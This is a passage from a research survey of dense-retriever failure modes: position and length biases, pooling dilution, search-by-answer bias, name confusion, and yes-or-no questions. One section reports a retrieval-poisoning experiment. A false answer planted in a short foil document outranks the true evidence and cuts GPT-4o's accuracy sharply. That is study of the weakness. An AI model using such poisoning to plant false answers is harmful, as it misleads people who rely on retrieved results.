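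All six models scored the evidence sentence higher at the start of a document than at the end. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval*, which first appeared as *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025), checked this on newer models without rearranging any text, by grouping SQuAD questions according to where the answer occurs in the passage. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large had an nDCG at 10 of 0.85 when the answer was in the first 100 characters, but 0.71 when it came after the 500th. NV-Embed-v2 fell only from 0.93 to 0.91, BM25 rose slightly, and the three rerankers stayed about the same. The bias is common in embedding models but not universal, and *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) links it to where the evidence appeared in the fine-tuning data.

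On literal match, *t* was between 13 and 18 for every model. At 16, the average difference is about as large as the standard deviation, so if the differences follow a bell curve, the document with the identical spelling wins in roughly 84% of pairs. Scoring the other spelling somewhat lower would be reasonable, since a reader who has never heard of the architect cannot be sure that Seyhun and Houshang Seyhoun are the same man.

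A preference for short documents or repeated query words is harder to call an error. Researchers have proposed rules that a sensible ranking formula should obey, known as retrieval axioms. According to one, described in *Towards Axiomatic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models* (2021), if two documents contain the query words equally often, the shorter one should rank higher. Another says that a document should rank above others of the same length if it contains more occurrences of a query word. BM25 follows both tendencies by design. In *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, van Marken and Petcu (2025) found that the dense retriever TAS-B also tracks how often a query word occurs. They traced this to three of its attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens.

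For someone who wants to know which series "Lost Verizon" belongs to, the single sentence is arguably the better result. A retriever's preference for it becomes a shortcut only if that preference outweighs the presence of the answer. In the tests by Fayyaz and colleagues, brevity, literal match and position had the strongest effects, and repetition had a weaker one. The version of Contriever trained on MS MARCO also gave higher average scores to documents that mentioned the head entity more often, and lower scores to longer documents.

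### How a longer text dilutes its evidence

Fayyaz and colleagues attribute the preference for shorter documents to pooling, which uses one vector to represent the evidence and everything around it. Unrelated content pulls that vector away from the evidence, which they call a pollution effect.

A theorem by Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, makes the dilution exact for a simplified model in which a text's vector is the plain average of its sentence vectors. Let *v*₁ to *v*ₖ be the vectors of the *k* sentences, each of length one, and μ their average. If *C* is the average of 1 − cosine over all pairs of sentences, then

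$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos(v_i,\mu)=\sqrt{1-\frac{k-1}{k}\,C}$$

Nine identical sentences have *C* = 0, and the text's vector matches each of them perfectly. The average match drops to 0.75 if every pair of sentences has a cosine of 0.5, and to 0.33 if all nine are at right angles to one another. Varied content therefore lowers the match, and length matters only to the extent that longer texts are more varied. Real models process sentences together instead of averaging their separate vectors, so Gao and colleagues tested one, bge-large. They joined ten sentences from scientific papers into one text and compared its vector with those of the separate sentences. The text's vector tended to lie further from the sentence vectors when the sentences were more varied (rank correlation 0.88).

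*Lost in a Single Vector* (2026) describes how a document that contains the answer can rank poorly in search because its vector under-represents the short span containing the answer. *SkillRep* (2026) measured this effect in documents that describe skills for AI agents. The researchers took the section of a document that best matched a request and deleted the words it shared with the request. The section's similarity to the request fell by 0.050, but the whole document's similarity fell by only 0.007.

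### When a document without the answer wins

Fayyaz and colleagues also ran a combined test, in which several of these preferences favor a document that doesn't contain the answer. One question asks who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. The first document, the foil, is short and puts the game's title first. It repeats the title twice and adds a sentence about the game's mixed reviews, but doesn't mention the publisher. The second document names Ubisoft as the publisher in a sentence placed between two copies of the same four sentences about Isa, a town in Nigeria.

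Picking at random would select the document with the answer for 50% of the questions. Contriever and RetroMAE each scored that document higher for 0.4% of them. Dragon-RoBERTa and the Contriever model trained on MS MARCO each reached 0.8%, Dragon+ 1.2% and COCO-DR 2.4%. The two additional models, ColBERTv2 (a late-interaction retriever) and ReasonIR-8B (a much larger retriever trained for reasoning tasks), did only a little better, at 7.6% and 8.0%.

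ColBERTv2's result is the most puzzling. The model does not pool its token vectors, and MaxSim counts only the best match for each query token, so repeating the title should add little to the score. The evidence sentence even contains "published", a close match for "publisher". One possible explanation is that the surrounding sentences alter the token vectors before matching. The answer's position may also matter. In *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap*, ColBERTv2's nDCG on SQuAD dropped from 0.92 for the earliest answers to 0.85 for the latest.

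The researchers then gave these documents to two OpenAI language models to measure the effect on retrieval-augmented generation. They also made a poisoned document by adding a sentence with a false but plausible answer (Electronic Arts, in the example) to the foil. Five of the six original retrievers scored the poisoned document higher than the evidence on every question, and Contriever did so on 98.8%. The table shows how often the language models answered correctly.

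| Document supplied | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence among unrelated sentences | 88.0% | 93.6% |
| None | 52.0% | 64.8% |
| Foil | 44.0% | 62.8% |
| Poisoned | 32.0% | 30.8% |

Both language models found the answer among the sentences about Isa with little trouble, so the evidence document was usable. The foil did slight harm, partly because a model sometimes replied that the document did not provide the information. GPT-4o scored 34 percentage points lower with the poisoned document than with no document.

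The models behind the last figure were told to answer "based on the given document", so a model that repeated the false answer was following its instructions. Each model also received only one document. A working system usually supplies several, and one of them might contain the true answer. The experiment shows how much a bad first result can harm a language model's answer when the model has no other document to use.

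### Was the foil such a bad choice?

Human graders distinguish passages that answer a question from passages that only seem related to it. In the passage task of the 2021 Deep Learning track at TREC, a long-running evaluation of search systems, assessors graded passages from 0 to 3. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2025) define the grades in *Overview of the TREC 2021 deep learning track*. A passage gets a 2 if its answer is "hidden amongst extraneous information". It gets a 1 if it seems related to the query but does not answer it, and the track's yes-or-no measures count a 1 as not relevant. The sentences about Isa fit the description of a 2, and the foil fits that of a 1.

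The retriever's choice is still easier to defend than the percentages make it seem. Eight of the nine sentences in the evidence document concern a Nigerian town. Suppose those eight all have the same vector and the evidence sentence has a vector at right angles to it. The average of the nine has a cosine of 0.99 with the town vector and 0.12 with the evidence vector, which accurately summarizes what the document is about. Hardly any real page about Isa contains the publisher of a video game, so a retriever that ranks by overall topic would seldom miss an answer by ignoring pages about the town.

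The combined test also changes length, position, repetition and topic together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. A fairer test would compare the foil with a page about the game that names Ubisoft in its fifth sentence. The theorem from Gao and colleagues implies much less dilution there, because the sentences resemble one another. The results of 0.4% to 8.0% show that everything else combined can outweigh the answer, but not that retrievers fail to detect it. The first test, in which most of the text was identical, suggests that the better models do detect it.

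Some evidence suggests the same problem occurs outside the constructed pairs. Before designing their tests, Fayyaz and colleagues examined 60 retrieval errors, some with more than one cause. They attributed 33 to long documents and 19 to a retrieved document that lacked the answer. In conversational search, where the query includes earlier turns of a dialogue, *From Topical Relevance to Answerability* (2026) reports that dense retrieval can omit passages that answer the question from its top 100 because their similarity to the query is low. Neither study measures how often a text as poor as the foil outranks a good one in a real collection.

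### Searching for the answer the model expects

Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) found in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* that retrievers favour passages that name an answer the model already rates as likely.

Their questions come from LAMA/TREx, a collection of facts in the same triple form. One question asks for Mukul Roy's country of citizenship, which is recorded as India. The researchers drew an alternative answer, Bulgaria, from the other answers recorded for the same relation. They then wrote one-sentence passages for two comparisons.

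The object contrast compares "Mukul Roy has citizenship in India" with "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria", which differs only in the country. The relation–object conflict compares the Bulgaria sentence with "Mukul Roy died in India", which names the expected country but doesn't give his citizenship.

To measure what a model expects, Avigad and colleagues attached the original language model's word-predicting component to the trained retriever, much as Ram and colleagues did to read DPR's vectors. They gave it "Mukul Roy is a citizen of" and compared the probabilities of the two countries:

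$$x=\ln p(\text{India})-\ln p(\text{Bulgaria})$$

Probabilities of 30% and 0.3%, for instance, would give *x* = ln 100, about 4.6. The measurement involves no passages. For each retriever, the researchers sampled 1,000 questions for which *x* was above zero, meaning that the model gave the recorded answer a higher probability than the alternative. Both answers had to be single tokens.

The eight retrievers are DPR, three versions of Spider (the basic version learned without labelled questions), Contriever, E5-large, and two Qwen3-Embedding models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The table shows the correlations between *x* and the score advantage of the passage with the expected answer.

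| Retriever | Object contrast: correlation | Expected answer preferred | Conflict: correlation | Wrong relation preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 0.21 | 62.5% | 0.19 | 36.6% |
| Spider | 0.29 | 66.9% | 0.22 | 40.6% |
| Spider-NQ | 0.41 | 75.0% | 0.30 | 42.5% |
| Spider-Trivia | 0.48 | 75.5% | 0.26 | 39.8% |
| Contriever | 0.29 | 72.3% | 0.13 | 38.2% |
| E5-large | 0.45 | 91.5% | 0.30 | 56.5% |
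| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 0.52 | 90.9% | 0.28 | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.47 | 94.6% | 0.29 | 65.0% |

In the object contrast, the preference would be 50% if the answer's identity had no influence, but it exceeded 90% for the Qwen and E5 models. In the conflict, a retriever that always followed the question's relation would never choose the wrong sentence. Six of the eight retrievers chose it less than half the time, so the relation does affect their choices. But Qwen3-Embedding-8B chose the wrong sentence, such as "died in India", in about two thirds of cases. Among the half of the questions where that model's expectation was strongest, it did so 75% of the time.

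The correlations are modest but consistent. A correlation of 0.30 means that the model's expectation accounts for 9% of the variation in the score differences, and 0.52 corresponds to 27%. When the researchers calculated the correlations separately for each combination of relation and retriever with at least 30 questions, 84 of 91 were positive in the object contrast and 75 of 91 in the conflict.

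They also measured *x* in each language model before any retrieval training. For most models, the correlations with the final retriever's scores hardly changed, which suggests that the expectation comes from pre-training. Avigad and colleagues expect the bias to grow as language models learn more facts. The larger Qwen model did choose the wrong relation more often than the smaller one, but its correlation in the object contrast was slightly lower.

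The average of 65% mixes near-answers with real confusions, because some wrong relations are much closer to the right one than others. When the question asked which country a city is the capital of, the competing sentence could say that the city is located in the expected country. Qwen3-Embedding-8B ranked such sentences higher 97% of the time. This is barely a mistake, because the alternative names a country that the city is probably not the capital of. When the question asked about diplomatic relations and the competing sentence mentioned a shared border, the same model never ranked the competing sentence higher.

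The Bulgarian sentence is presumably false, so a searcher who wants the truth may prefer to see it ranked low. To rule out this explanation, Avigad and colleagues used QAMPARI, a set of questions that each have many correct answers, with passages from a natural collection. They compared correct answers among the model's five most probable answers with correct answers outside its top 20. All the retrievers they evaluated ranked evidence for the more probable answers higher on average. Falsehood can't explain this gap because every answer compared is correct, but familiar answers may also have more or clearer passages written about them, which could explain some of it.

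### Too little weight and too much

The two sets of results are consistent if the retriever never checks whether a passage answers the question. The passage's vector is fixed in advance, so an answer can raise the score only to the extent that the question's vector already points towards it, as DPR's vector for the Supreme Court question points towards "nine". The vector for a question about Leonessa's sister city probably doesn't point towards "Gonesse". The score then depends mostly on the name "Leonessa", and a passage that repeats the name scores as well as one that contains the answer.

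Whether an answer changes the ranking also depends on the size of the competing cues. Suppose an expected answer raises a passage's similarity by 0.03, while burying the evidence in unrelated text lowers it by 0.20. In the Mukul Roy comparisons, both sentences are short and name him once, so 0.03 can be enough to rank "died in India" first. It is too little to outrank the foil, which repeats the name.

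This explanation is an inference from two separate experiments. Rerunning the foil contest with the questions sorted by *x* would test it. If the explanation is right, retrievers should find the buried answer more often when they already favor it, so the bias would help most on questions where a search is least needed. Avigad and colleagues point to the reverse case, in which a fact has changed since pre-training and the retriever ranks the outdated answer above the current one.

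## Why do retrievers confuse names?

In the experiment with *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the retrievers chose a text about the right game. When a retriever confuses names, it chooses a text about a different person, place or work. The jina-embeddings-v3 report describes partial matches and cases where retrievers mistake titles for ordinary words. Retrievers can also confuse names that several people share, or names so rare that the model hardly represents them.

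| Error | Someone asks about | The retriever returns |
|---|---|---|
| Partial match | Sofia Albert | A page about Albert Stone |
| Title read as ordinary words | The novel *The Company* | A page about a company |
| Shared name | Michael Jordan, the computer scientist | A page about the basketball player |
| Rare name | Arve Furset | A page about someone with a similar biography |

### Easy questions about obscure names

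In *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) built the EntityQuestions dataset from fact triples in Wikidata, a public database. They used one template for each of 24 relations to turn the triples into questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" They used only facts supported by a sentence in Wikipedia and sampled up to 1,000 for each relation. The table shows how often at least one of the top 20 passages contained the answer.

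| Questions | DPR trained on NQ | DPR trained on four datasets | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80.1% | 79.4% | 64.4% |
| EntityQuestions, average of 24 relations | 49.7% | 56.7% | 72.0% |
| What is the capital of …? | 77.3% | 78.9% | 90.6% |
| Where was … born? | 25.4% | 41.8% | 75.3% |
| Who is … married to? | 35.6% | 48.1% | 89.7% |
| Who is …'s child? | 19.2% | 33.8% | 85.0% |

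DPR beat BM25 by 16 points on real search questions but lost by 22 on these simpler ones, with the widest gaps on questions about people. Any passage that contains the answer counts as a success, so if the question is where someone was born and the answer is London, a passage about a different Londoner counts too. The table therefore gives an upper limit on how often DPR found the right person.

To see whether rarity was the problem, the researchers sorted names by how many Wikipedia links point to their articles. DPR did well on the most-linked names but got worse quickly as names became rarer, while BM25 changed less. DPR also did better on names that appeared in its training questions.

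A further experiment suggests that missing knowledge may not fully explain this, because DPR could handle names it had never seen in training once it had been trained on the same kind of question. Sciavolino and colleagues trained DPR on up to 8,000 facts of a single relation that shared no tokens with the test facts. Accuracy on birthplaces rose from 25.4% to 73.9%, close to BM25. On questions about who created something, it rose from 54.1% to 80.0%, above BM25's 72.6%. The exact phrasing hardly mattered, since training on "What is the birthplace of …?" worked just as well for "Where was … born?"

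Most of the improvement came from updating the passage encoder. Accuracy on birthplace questions reached 72.8% when the researchers updated only that encoder, but only 45.4% when they updated only the question encoder. In a plot of the passage vectors, passages that answer birthplace questions were clustered together before the extra training and spread out afterwards. This suggests that the clustering had made it hard for a question vector to pick out one person.

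Training on one relation did not generalize well to others. Training on birthplaces raised the EntityQuestions average from 49.7% to 56.2%, but birthplaces alone accounted for 2.0 of those 6.5 points, and the other 23 relations gained about 4.7 points each on average. Accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 80.1% to 62.8%. Mixing the old training questions back in limited that loss but lowered the EntityQuestions average to 47.4%, below its starting point. The same happened with headquarters (49.5%) and creators (44.1%). A related thesis, *Towards Universal Dense Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Sciavolino, 2021), trained on seven relations together. Accuracy on those seven rose from 48.2% to 82.3%, but on seven others it rose only from 59.0% to 65.3%, below BM25's 73.8%.

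A more robust passage encoder helped more. Sciavolino and colleagues trained one on PAQ, a set of automatically generated questions about many details in each of about 10 million passages. It averaged 59.3% on EntityQuestions, while a comparable encoder trained on NQ averaged 45.1%. They then froze the passage vectors and trained a separate question encoder for each relation, which raised the averages to 68.4% with the PAQ-trained passage encoder and 61.6% with the NQ-trained one. A single question encoder for all 24 relations reached 65.4% and 53.0%, respectively.

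These results describe BERT-based models from 2020 and 2021. Later work on EntityQuestions has also used small models. For example, *Dynamic Injection of Entity Knowledge into Dense Retrievers* (2025), which gives retrievers embeddings for 7.2 million Wikipedia entities, builds on BERT and the similarly sized RetroMAE. The evidence for larger models comes from related tasks and is more favourable. *LELA* (2026) tested whether models could choose the right entity for a mention from a list of candidates. Qwen3-Embedding-4B ranked the right one in its top ten 89.9% of the time, compared with 65.0% for BM25. *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025) found that commercial embeddings carry a substantial signal from an author's name, and that initials, missing accents or a "Last, First" order typically changed this signal by less than 12%. Both tasks are easier than finding one obscure person among 21 million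 passages, so it is unclear how much of the old gap remains.

### Names in pieces

A tokeniser's fixed vocabulary contains whole tokens for common words but only fragments of many rare ones. In the passages that Ram and colleagues fed to DPR, "Reba McEntire" becomes five pieces: "re", "ba", "mc", "ent" and "ire". No single piece identifies the singer, so the model has to combine them. Similar names can also be tokenised differently. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026), which studies language models rather than retrievers, gives the example of "Emily" and "Emilee".

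Pooling makes this harder. Suppose every token had its own vector of length one, at right angles to all the others, and a text's vector was the average of its tokens' vectors. "Sofia Albert" and "Albert Stone" share one of their two tokens, so their cosine similarity would be 0.5. In a biography of 100 different tokens, replacing a four-token name with four new tokens would leave the other 96 unchanged, so the two versions would have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Real models can do better because each token's vector depends on its context, and because training can increase the weight they give names, as the training on birthplaces apparently did.

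Comparing two versions of BM25 gives a rough estimate of how much splitting words into pieces hurts retrieval. Ram and colleagues ran BM25 on whole words and then on the word pieces that BERT uses. Accuracy fell from 71.4% to 66.2% on EntityQuestions, but by only 0.6 points on TriviaQA. DPR, which uses the same pieces, scored 49.7% on EntityQuestions. If splitting hurts DPR as much as it hurts BM25, it explains about 5 of the 22 points between DPR and ordinary BM25, and the rest arises when the model turns the pieces into a vector.

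Their attempt to put missing words back into DPR's vectors supports this. On the EntityQuestions development set, adding every token with equal weight raised accuracy from 50.4% to 57.7%, and giving rarer tokens more weight raised it to 65.2%. About half of the gain therefore came from emphasising rare tokens, which a plain average cannot do.

The same work examines DPR's vector for a passage about "Does He Love You", a duet by Reba McEntire and Linda Davis. The vector's 20 most probable tokens include "he", "you", "him", "she", "love" and "does", but not "song", "duet" or any piece of the singers' names. The vector seems to represent the title as an ordinary sentence about someone's feelings, so it has little to match "reba" in the question "who sings does he love me with reba". This is a single example, and a token list does not determine a passage's rank, so it shows how the error could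 happen but not how common it is.

*Synthetic Pre-Training for Robustness in Information Retrieval* (Reddy, 2022) looked for neglected names in another way. DPR represents a passage by the vector of a marker at its start, so Reddy measured how much attention each name received from that marker. In a passage about scientific management, the book title "principles of scientific management" received the most attention, and a question about it scored 86.8. A question that mentioned "twentieth century", which received less attention, scored 78.0. The difference was much smaller across 20,000 passages, where questions about the names with the most attention averaged 73.7 and questions about those with the least averaged 72.1.

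Reddy then generated training questions about the neglected names and mixed them with ordinary synthetic questions. Training on this mix instead of the same number of ordinary questions raised top-five accuracy from 68.4% to 69.0% on Natural Questions and from 53.2% to 53.9% on WebQuestions, another set of search queries. The gains are small, but synthetic data brought no improvement on names in jina-embeddings-v3.

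Recent models also keep information in their token vectors that their final vector lacks. *NER Retriever* (2025) searches for names of a given type. Its precision was 0.19 with the vector of a name's last token and 0.03 with the vector at the end of the text. *Beyond the Final Embedding* (2026) used token vectors from Qwen3-Embedding-4B to search records of long conversations, which raised recall at 10 on one benchmark from 41.6% to 67.8%. That benchmark does not isolate names, but the result shows that a current embedding model can lose details when it produces its final vector.

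### The granularity dilemma

Training a model to notice every name also has a drawback, which Xu and colleagues call the granularity dilemma. They first built CapRetrieval, a test modeled on searching for photos on a phone. They took pictures from personal albums, used GPT-4o to write a short Chinese caption for each and checked the captions by hand. The test has 3,024 captions and 404 short queries, such as "watermelon" and "purple flower".

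Annotators graded every caption against every query, about 1.2 million pairs. A caption about sunlight streaming through evening clouds gets a 2 for "sunset" because it almost certainly describes one, while a floor plan gets a 1 for "real estate purchase" because it is only related. Because every pair is graded, a retriever does not lose points for finding a relevant but unlabelled caption. Many of the queries concern everyday things and events, so the results apply to proper names mainly by analogy.

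Without extra training, all the embedding models beat BM25, which had an nDCG@10 of 66.5. They scored between 76.3 and 86.6, with GTE-7B the best, while people scored 97.8 on a tenth of the test. Larger models did not always score higher, as a GTE model with 0.1 billion parameters scored 79.7 and one with 1.5 billion scored 77.4.

BM25 had a low average score, but on queries for a single person, place, object or concept, it did better than the 0.1-billion-parameter BGE model 40% of the time and worse 28% of the time. BGE's advantage came largely from complicated queries, where it did better 73% of the time and worse 7%. The embedding models sometimes missed captions that contained the query word. For "shoe", they ranked a caption about a box with a no-trampling symbol above captions that mentioned shoes. For "purple flower", they returned purple butterflies, much as a search for "Sofia Albert"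 returns Albert Stone.

Xu and colleagues then trained the small BGE model on queries written by a language model, using a contrastive loss with in-batch negatives. They compared keyword queries with summary queries. For a caption about a Shanghai electricity bill, the keywords included "bill" and "payment status", while the summaries included "Electricity usage details from May to September 2021". The passages were either 20,000 existing texts, mostly web articles and titles, or new image captions, excluding any that closely resembled the test captions. They also tested the models on EcomRetrieval and VideoRetrieval, where the documents are product titles and video titles. The table gives nDCG at 10.

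| Training passages | Training queries | CapRetrieval | EcomRetrieval | VideoRetrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 78.9 | 64.6 | 69.9 |
| Web texts | Summaries | 84.7 | 63.3 | 68.7 |
| Web texts | Keywords | 87.2 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| Web texts | Both | 86.5 | 60.9 | 64.9 |
| Captions | Summaries | 84.6 | 62.5 | 67.5 |
| Captions | Keywords | 88.6 | 58.3 | 61.6 |
| Captions | Both | 91.8 | 60.2 | 65.2 |

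With both kinds of query on captions, the small model beat GTE-7B by more than 5 points. Keywords helped more than summaries on CapRetrieval but hurt more on the other two tests. In one case, a user searched for the second season of the Chinese edition of the television show *Alone*. The model trained on keywords gave too much weight to "Season 2" or "Chinese" and too little to the show.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. It represents the title, season and language as three vectors at right angles, with equal weight. The second season of a different show, also in Chinese, shares two of the three elements with the query, so their cosine similarity is 0.67. Another season of *Alone* in another language shares only the title and gets 0.33. If the title has three times the weight of each other element, the wrong show drops to 0.18 and *Alone* rises to 0.82. Xu and colleagues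 suspect that the model learned from their keywords which concepts a passage contains but not which of them matter most. Real search queries and clicks contain some of that information, because people tend to search for what is important to them.

The conflict may be less strict than the word "dilemma" suggests. With captions, adding summaries to the keywords improved all three scores. Every version, even those trained only on summaries, also got worse on product and video titles, so some of the loss probably comes from moving the model away from its original training data. The experiment covers only one small model, but it does show that paying more attention to names is not enough and that the model also has to learn which name a query is mainly about.

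### Several people with the same name

Sometimes the retriever matches a name perfectly, but several people share that name. In *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) used Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the subjects a name can refer to. For each name, they looked for two passages, about different subjects, that shared a run of four to nine words. This favoured passages that were on similar topics but were not near-copies. A language model then wrote a question that the two passages answer differently, and another model looked for answers in the articles on the remaining subjects.

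One question in the dataset asks which state Judge Day was born in. The answer is Alabama for Charles Bernard Day, Rhode Island for Edward William Day and Ohio for William Louis Day. The dataset contains 36,098 such questions, with an average of 2.9 answers each. When the researchers checked 100 by hand, they found wrong answers in 4% and passages that covered more than one subject in 2%.

Lee and colleagues retrieved five passages per question with GTR, a dense retriever. On average, only 1.2 of the five counted as correct, so the results left out most of the people a question could refer to. That average overstates the problem somewhat, since another passage from the right article might also contain the answer but would not count. Whether the retriever made a mistake is also debatable, because the question doesn't specify which Judge Day the user means, and returning the best-known one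 could be sensible. An error is clear only if the query includes a detail that identifies the person. Sciavolino and colleagues mention AmbER, a test set of such queries, on which models did much worse on rare entities than on common ones.

The missing passages limit what a language model can answer. Lee and colleagues scored GPT-4 on how much of each answer it gave together with the right person's full name. It scored 0.47 with the correct passages and 0.27 with the retrieved ones. Even 0.47 is low, so retrieval is only part of the problem. Given the correct passages about two senators named Grundy, Llama2-7b described them as one man who served from 1929 to 1930 and "again" from 1829 to 1838.

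### Matching words and linking names

BM25 handles partial matches well because it limits how much repeating a word can raise a page's score. Suppose "Sofia" and "Albert" are equally rare and all pages have average length. With the settings that Karpukhin and colleagues used, a page that contains each word once scores 2.00, while a page about Albert Stone stays below 1.9 however often it repeats "Albert". But BM25 does not account for whether the words are next to each other, so a page that mentions Sofia Loren and Albert Einstein once each would also score 2.00. It also cannot distinguish two Michael Jordans by name, and "the" and "company" are too common to identify a novel called "The Company".

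Matching words alongside a dense retriever should therefore help mainly with rare names and partial matches. Chen and colleagues added a second encoder that imitates BM25 to a dense system. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) instead pairs a dense retriever with a matcher that compares sequences of characters. The dense retriever can connect "OKC" with "Oklahoma City" but may miss the misspelling "Montegomery", which the character matcher catches easily. Each supplies 30 candidates, and rerankers choose among them. Replacing the character matcher with 30 more dense candidates did not change average accuracy, but the system missed more short names, and accuracy on place names without a country or region fell by about a point. The extra matching therefore brings only a small gain when the system already has a strong dense retriever and a reranker.

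Entity linking goes further by working out which person or thing a name refers to. In *Entity Retrieval for Answering Entity-Centric Questions*, Shavarani and Sarkar (2024) directly looked up the Wikipedia article for the name in a question and gave its first 100 words to the language model LLaMA 3. For the other retrievers, they gave the model the top four passages. The table shows how often the model's answer exactly matched the expected one.

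| Text supplied to LLaMA 3 | EntityQuestions | FactoidQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9% | 30.5% |
| DPR passages | 20.7% | 29.8% |
| BM25 passages | 23.4% | 32.4% |
| Article for the annotated name | 25.7% | 33.6% |
| Article found by an automatic linker | 24.4% | 28.7% |

Linking beat BM25 on both datasets when the correct article was supplied. With an automatic linker, it scored one point higher than BM25 on EntityQuestions but almost four points lower on FactoidQA, a set of handwritten questions about Wikipedia articles. The linker found a name in only 65.6% of questions in EntityQuestions and 56.5% in FactoidQA, and LLaMA 3 received no text for the rest. In one successful case, LLaMA 3 correctly named Bobigny as the capital of Seine-Saint-Denis when given the linked article, but answered "Saint-Denis" when given passages from BM25 or DPR.

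Shavarani and Sarkar used only the EntityQuestions examples whose names belong to the 500,000 most-linked Wikipedia pages, so their results provide little evidence about obscure names. *Think Before You Link* (2026) suggests that retrieval can help to link those names, and that the extra text is most useful when the model does not already know the name. A system that combined retrieval with a reasoning model was 6.9 points more accurate than the language model Pangea on a full multilingual dataset, and 5.5 to 23.3 points more accurate on subsets of rare names. Adding BM25 results to a model without step-by-step reasoning lowered its accuracy by 4.9 points overall but raised it by 8.1 to 12.6 points on some of the rare-name subsets.

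A retriever can also get this information in advance. *With Argus Eyes* (Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily eight retrievers find entities through related ones, such as St. Martin's Church through Romanesque architecture. Each retriever ranked the target among 800 candidates and succeeded if it placed the target in the top 50. Contriever succeeded about 11% of the time, compared with 6% for random ranking. Some failures are understandable, since a church is only one of many possible results for an architectural style.

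The researchers then trained a small model to predict from an entity's vector how hard it would be to find. For names predicted to be hard to find, they looked up descriptions in Wikipedia and added copies of the documents, expanded with those descriptions, to the index. On ImpliRet, a benchmark that requires background knowledge, this raised jina-embeddings-v3's nDCG at 10 from 17.9 to 20.8. With BGE-M3, expanding randomly chosen names raised the ImpliRet score from 21.1 to 23.1, while expanding the ones predicted to be hard raised it to 36.2. But Taghavi and colleagues found the descriptions by running BM25 on the name alone, so a document about the less famous of two Michael Jordans could get a description of the more famous one.

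## Why do yes-or-no questions retrieve the wrong documents?

A retriever can return a page that matches every name in a question but doesn't answer it. Yes-or-no questions are prone to this because they already contain the statement the searcher wants to check. "Where was Arve Furset born?" needs a passage that supplies a place, while "Was Arve Furset born in Norway?" already names one and asks only whether it is correct. A useful passage may confirm the statement, deny it or give facts that imply the answer, and it doesn't need to contain "yes" or "no". *Controllable Decontextualization of Yes/No Question and Answers into Factual Statements* (2024) gives an example in which the question "Did Sandy want coffee?" is answered with "She'd rather have water."

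Passages often answer yes-or-no questions only indirectly. *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) contains 16,000 yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia passage that answers it. The passage directly asserted or denied the point in only 38.7% of the examples that Clark and colleagues sorted by the reasoning required. For "Did Bonnie Blair's daughter make the Olympic team?", the passage says only that she competed at the Olympic trials. A reader infers "no" because the article would have mentioned it if she had qualified. Clark and colleagues suspect that people ask yes-or-no questions when they want more complicated information, because they can ask for a simple fact directly, as in "When was Obama born?"

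### How a restatement can beat a refutation

One BoolQ question is "Is the sea snake the most venomous snake?" The answer is no, because according to the accompanying passage the inland taipan has the most toxic venom, drop for drop. The table compares a paraphrase of that passage with two invented passages. It assumes that a model gives each idea equal weight and its own direction, at right angles to the others. The question contains three ideas: sea snakes, strength of venom and a comparison of all snakes.

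| Passage | Ideas shared with the question | Other ideas | Cosine | Settles the question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People often wonder whether the sea snake is the most venomous snake. | 3 | None | 1.00 | No |
| Drop for drop, the inland taipan has the most toxic venom of any snake. | 2 | The taipan | 0.67 | Yes |
| Sea snakes live in warm coastal waters. | 1 | Habitat | 0.41 | No |

The refutation scores lower because it introduces the taipan and leaves out the sea snake. Weak vocabulary is not the cause, since the imaginary model treats "toxic" and "venomous" as the same idea. Plain similarity does not teach a retriever to discount restatements, but training on questions and answers can. The retrieval mode of jina-embeddings-v3 partly discounted them when Wang and colleagues tested copied sentence structure.

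Besides ranking undecided passages too highly, the model may fail to distinguish a claim from its negation. If it has no direction for "not", it gives both "The sea snake is the most venomous snake" and "The sea snake is not the most venomous snake" a score of 1.00. The answer may also depend on several facts, such as the taipan living on land, and these could be in different documents.

### Passages that take no position

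BoolQ supplies the right passage and tests only whether a model can answer the question from it, so it does not measure how often retrievers return passages that leave the question undecided. Clark and colleagues also kept a question only if a Wikipedia page was among Google's first five results, which removed some of the questions that are hard to search for.

Disputed questions provide closer evidence. Chen and Choi (2024), in *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, built BERDS, a benchmark of questions such as "Will ChatGPT do more harm than good?", each with two or more positions. In the part that comes from the debate website Kialo, 91% of the questions are yes-or-no questions. The researchers searched a web snapshot of 906 million passages and had a language model judge whether each of the top five passages contained one of the positions. These are the results for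 the Kialo questions:

| Retriever | Passages that contain a listed position | Questions with every position covered |
|---|---|---|
| DPR | 13.9% | 5.4% |
| BM25 | 43.3% | 24.2% |
| Contriever, trained on MS MARCO | 55.0% | 28.9% |
| Contriever with the TART reranker | 56.5% | 32.8% |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 66.9% | 40.3% |

Even with NV-Embed-v2, a third of the passages contained none of the positions. Some may still have been useful, since a passage can supply a relevant fact without taking a side. The judge also made mistakes; it agreed with human labels 87.6% of the time. But the collection usually did contain the missing positions, since the top 100 passages from the other four systems together covered every position for 85.3% of the Kialo questions.

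When the retrievers found only one side, it was usually the one that answered "yes". The web may contain more text on that side, so Chen and Choi also used a statement of each position as the query. In Wikipedia, the results shifted toward whichever side the query stated. The collection was the same both times, so the query's wording must have caused the shift. A yes-or-no question also states one side, which could make documents that refute it harder to retrieve.

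One remedy is to have GPT-4 write out several positions and search for each. Averaged over the whole benchmark, Contriever then covered every position for 33.7% of questions on the web snapshot, up from 30.6%. On pages found through Google, the share fell from 26.4% to 24.8%.

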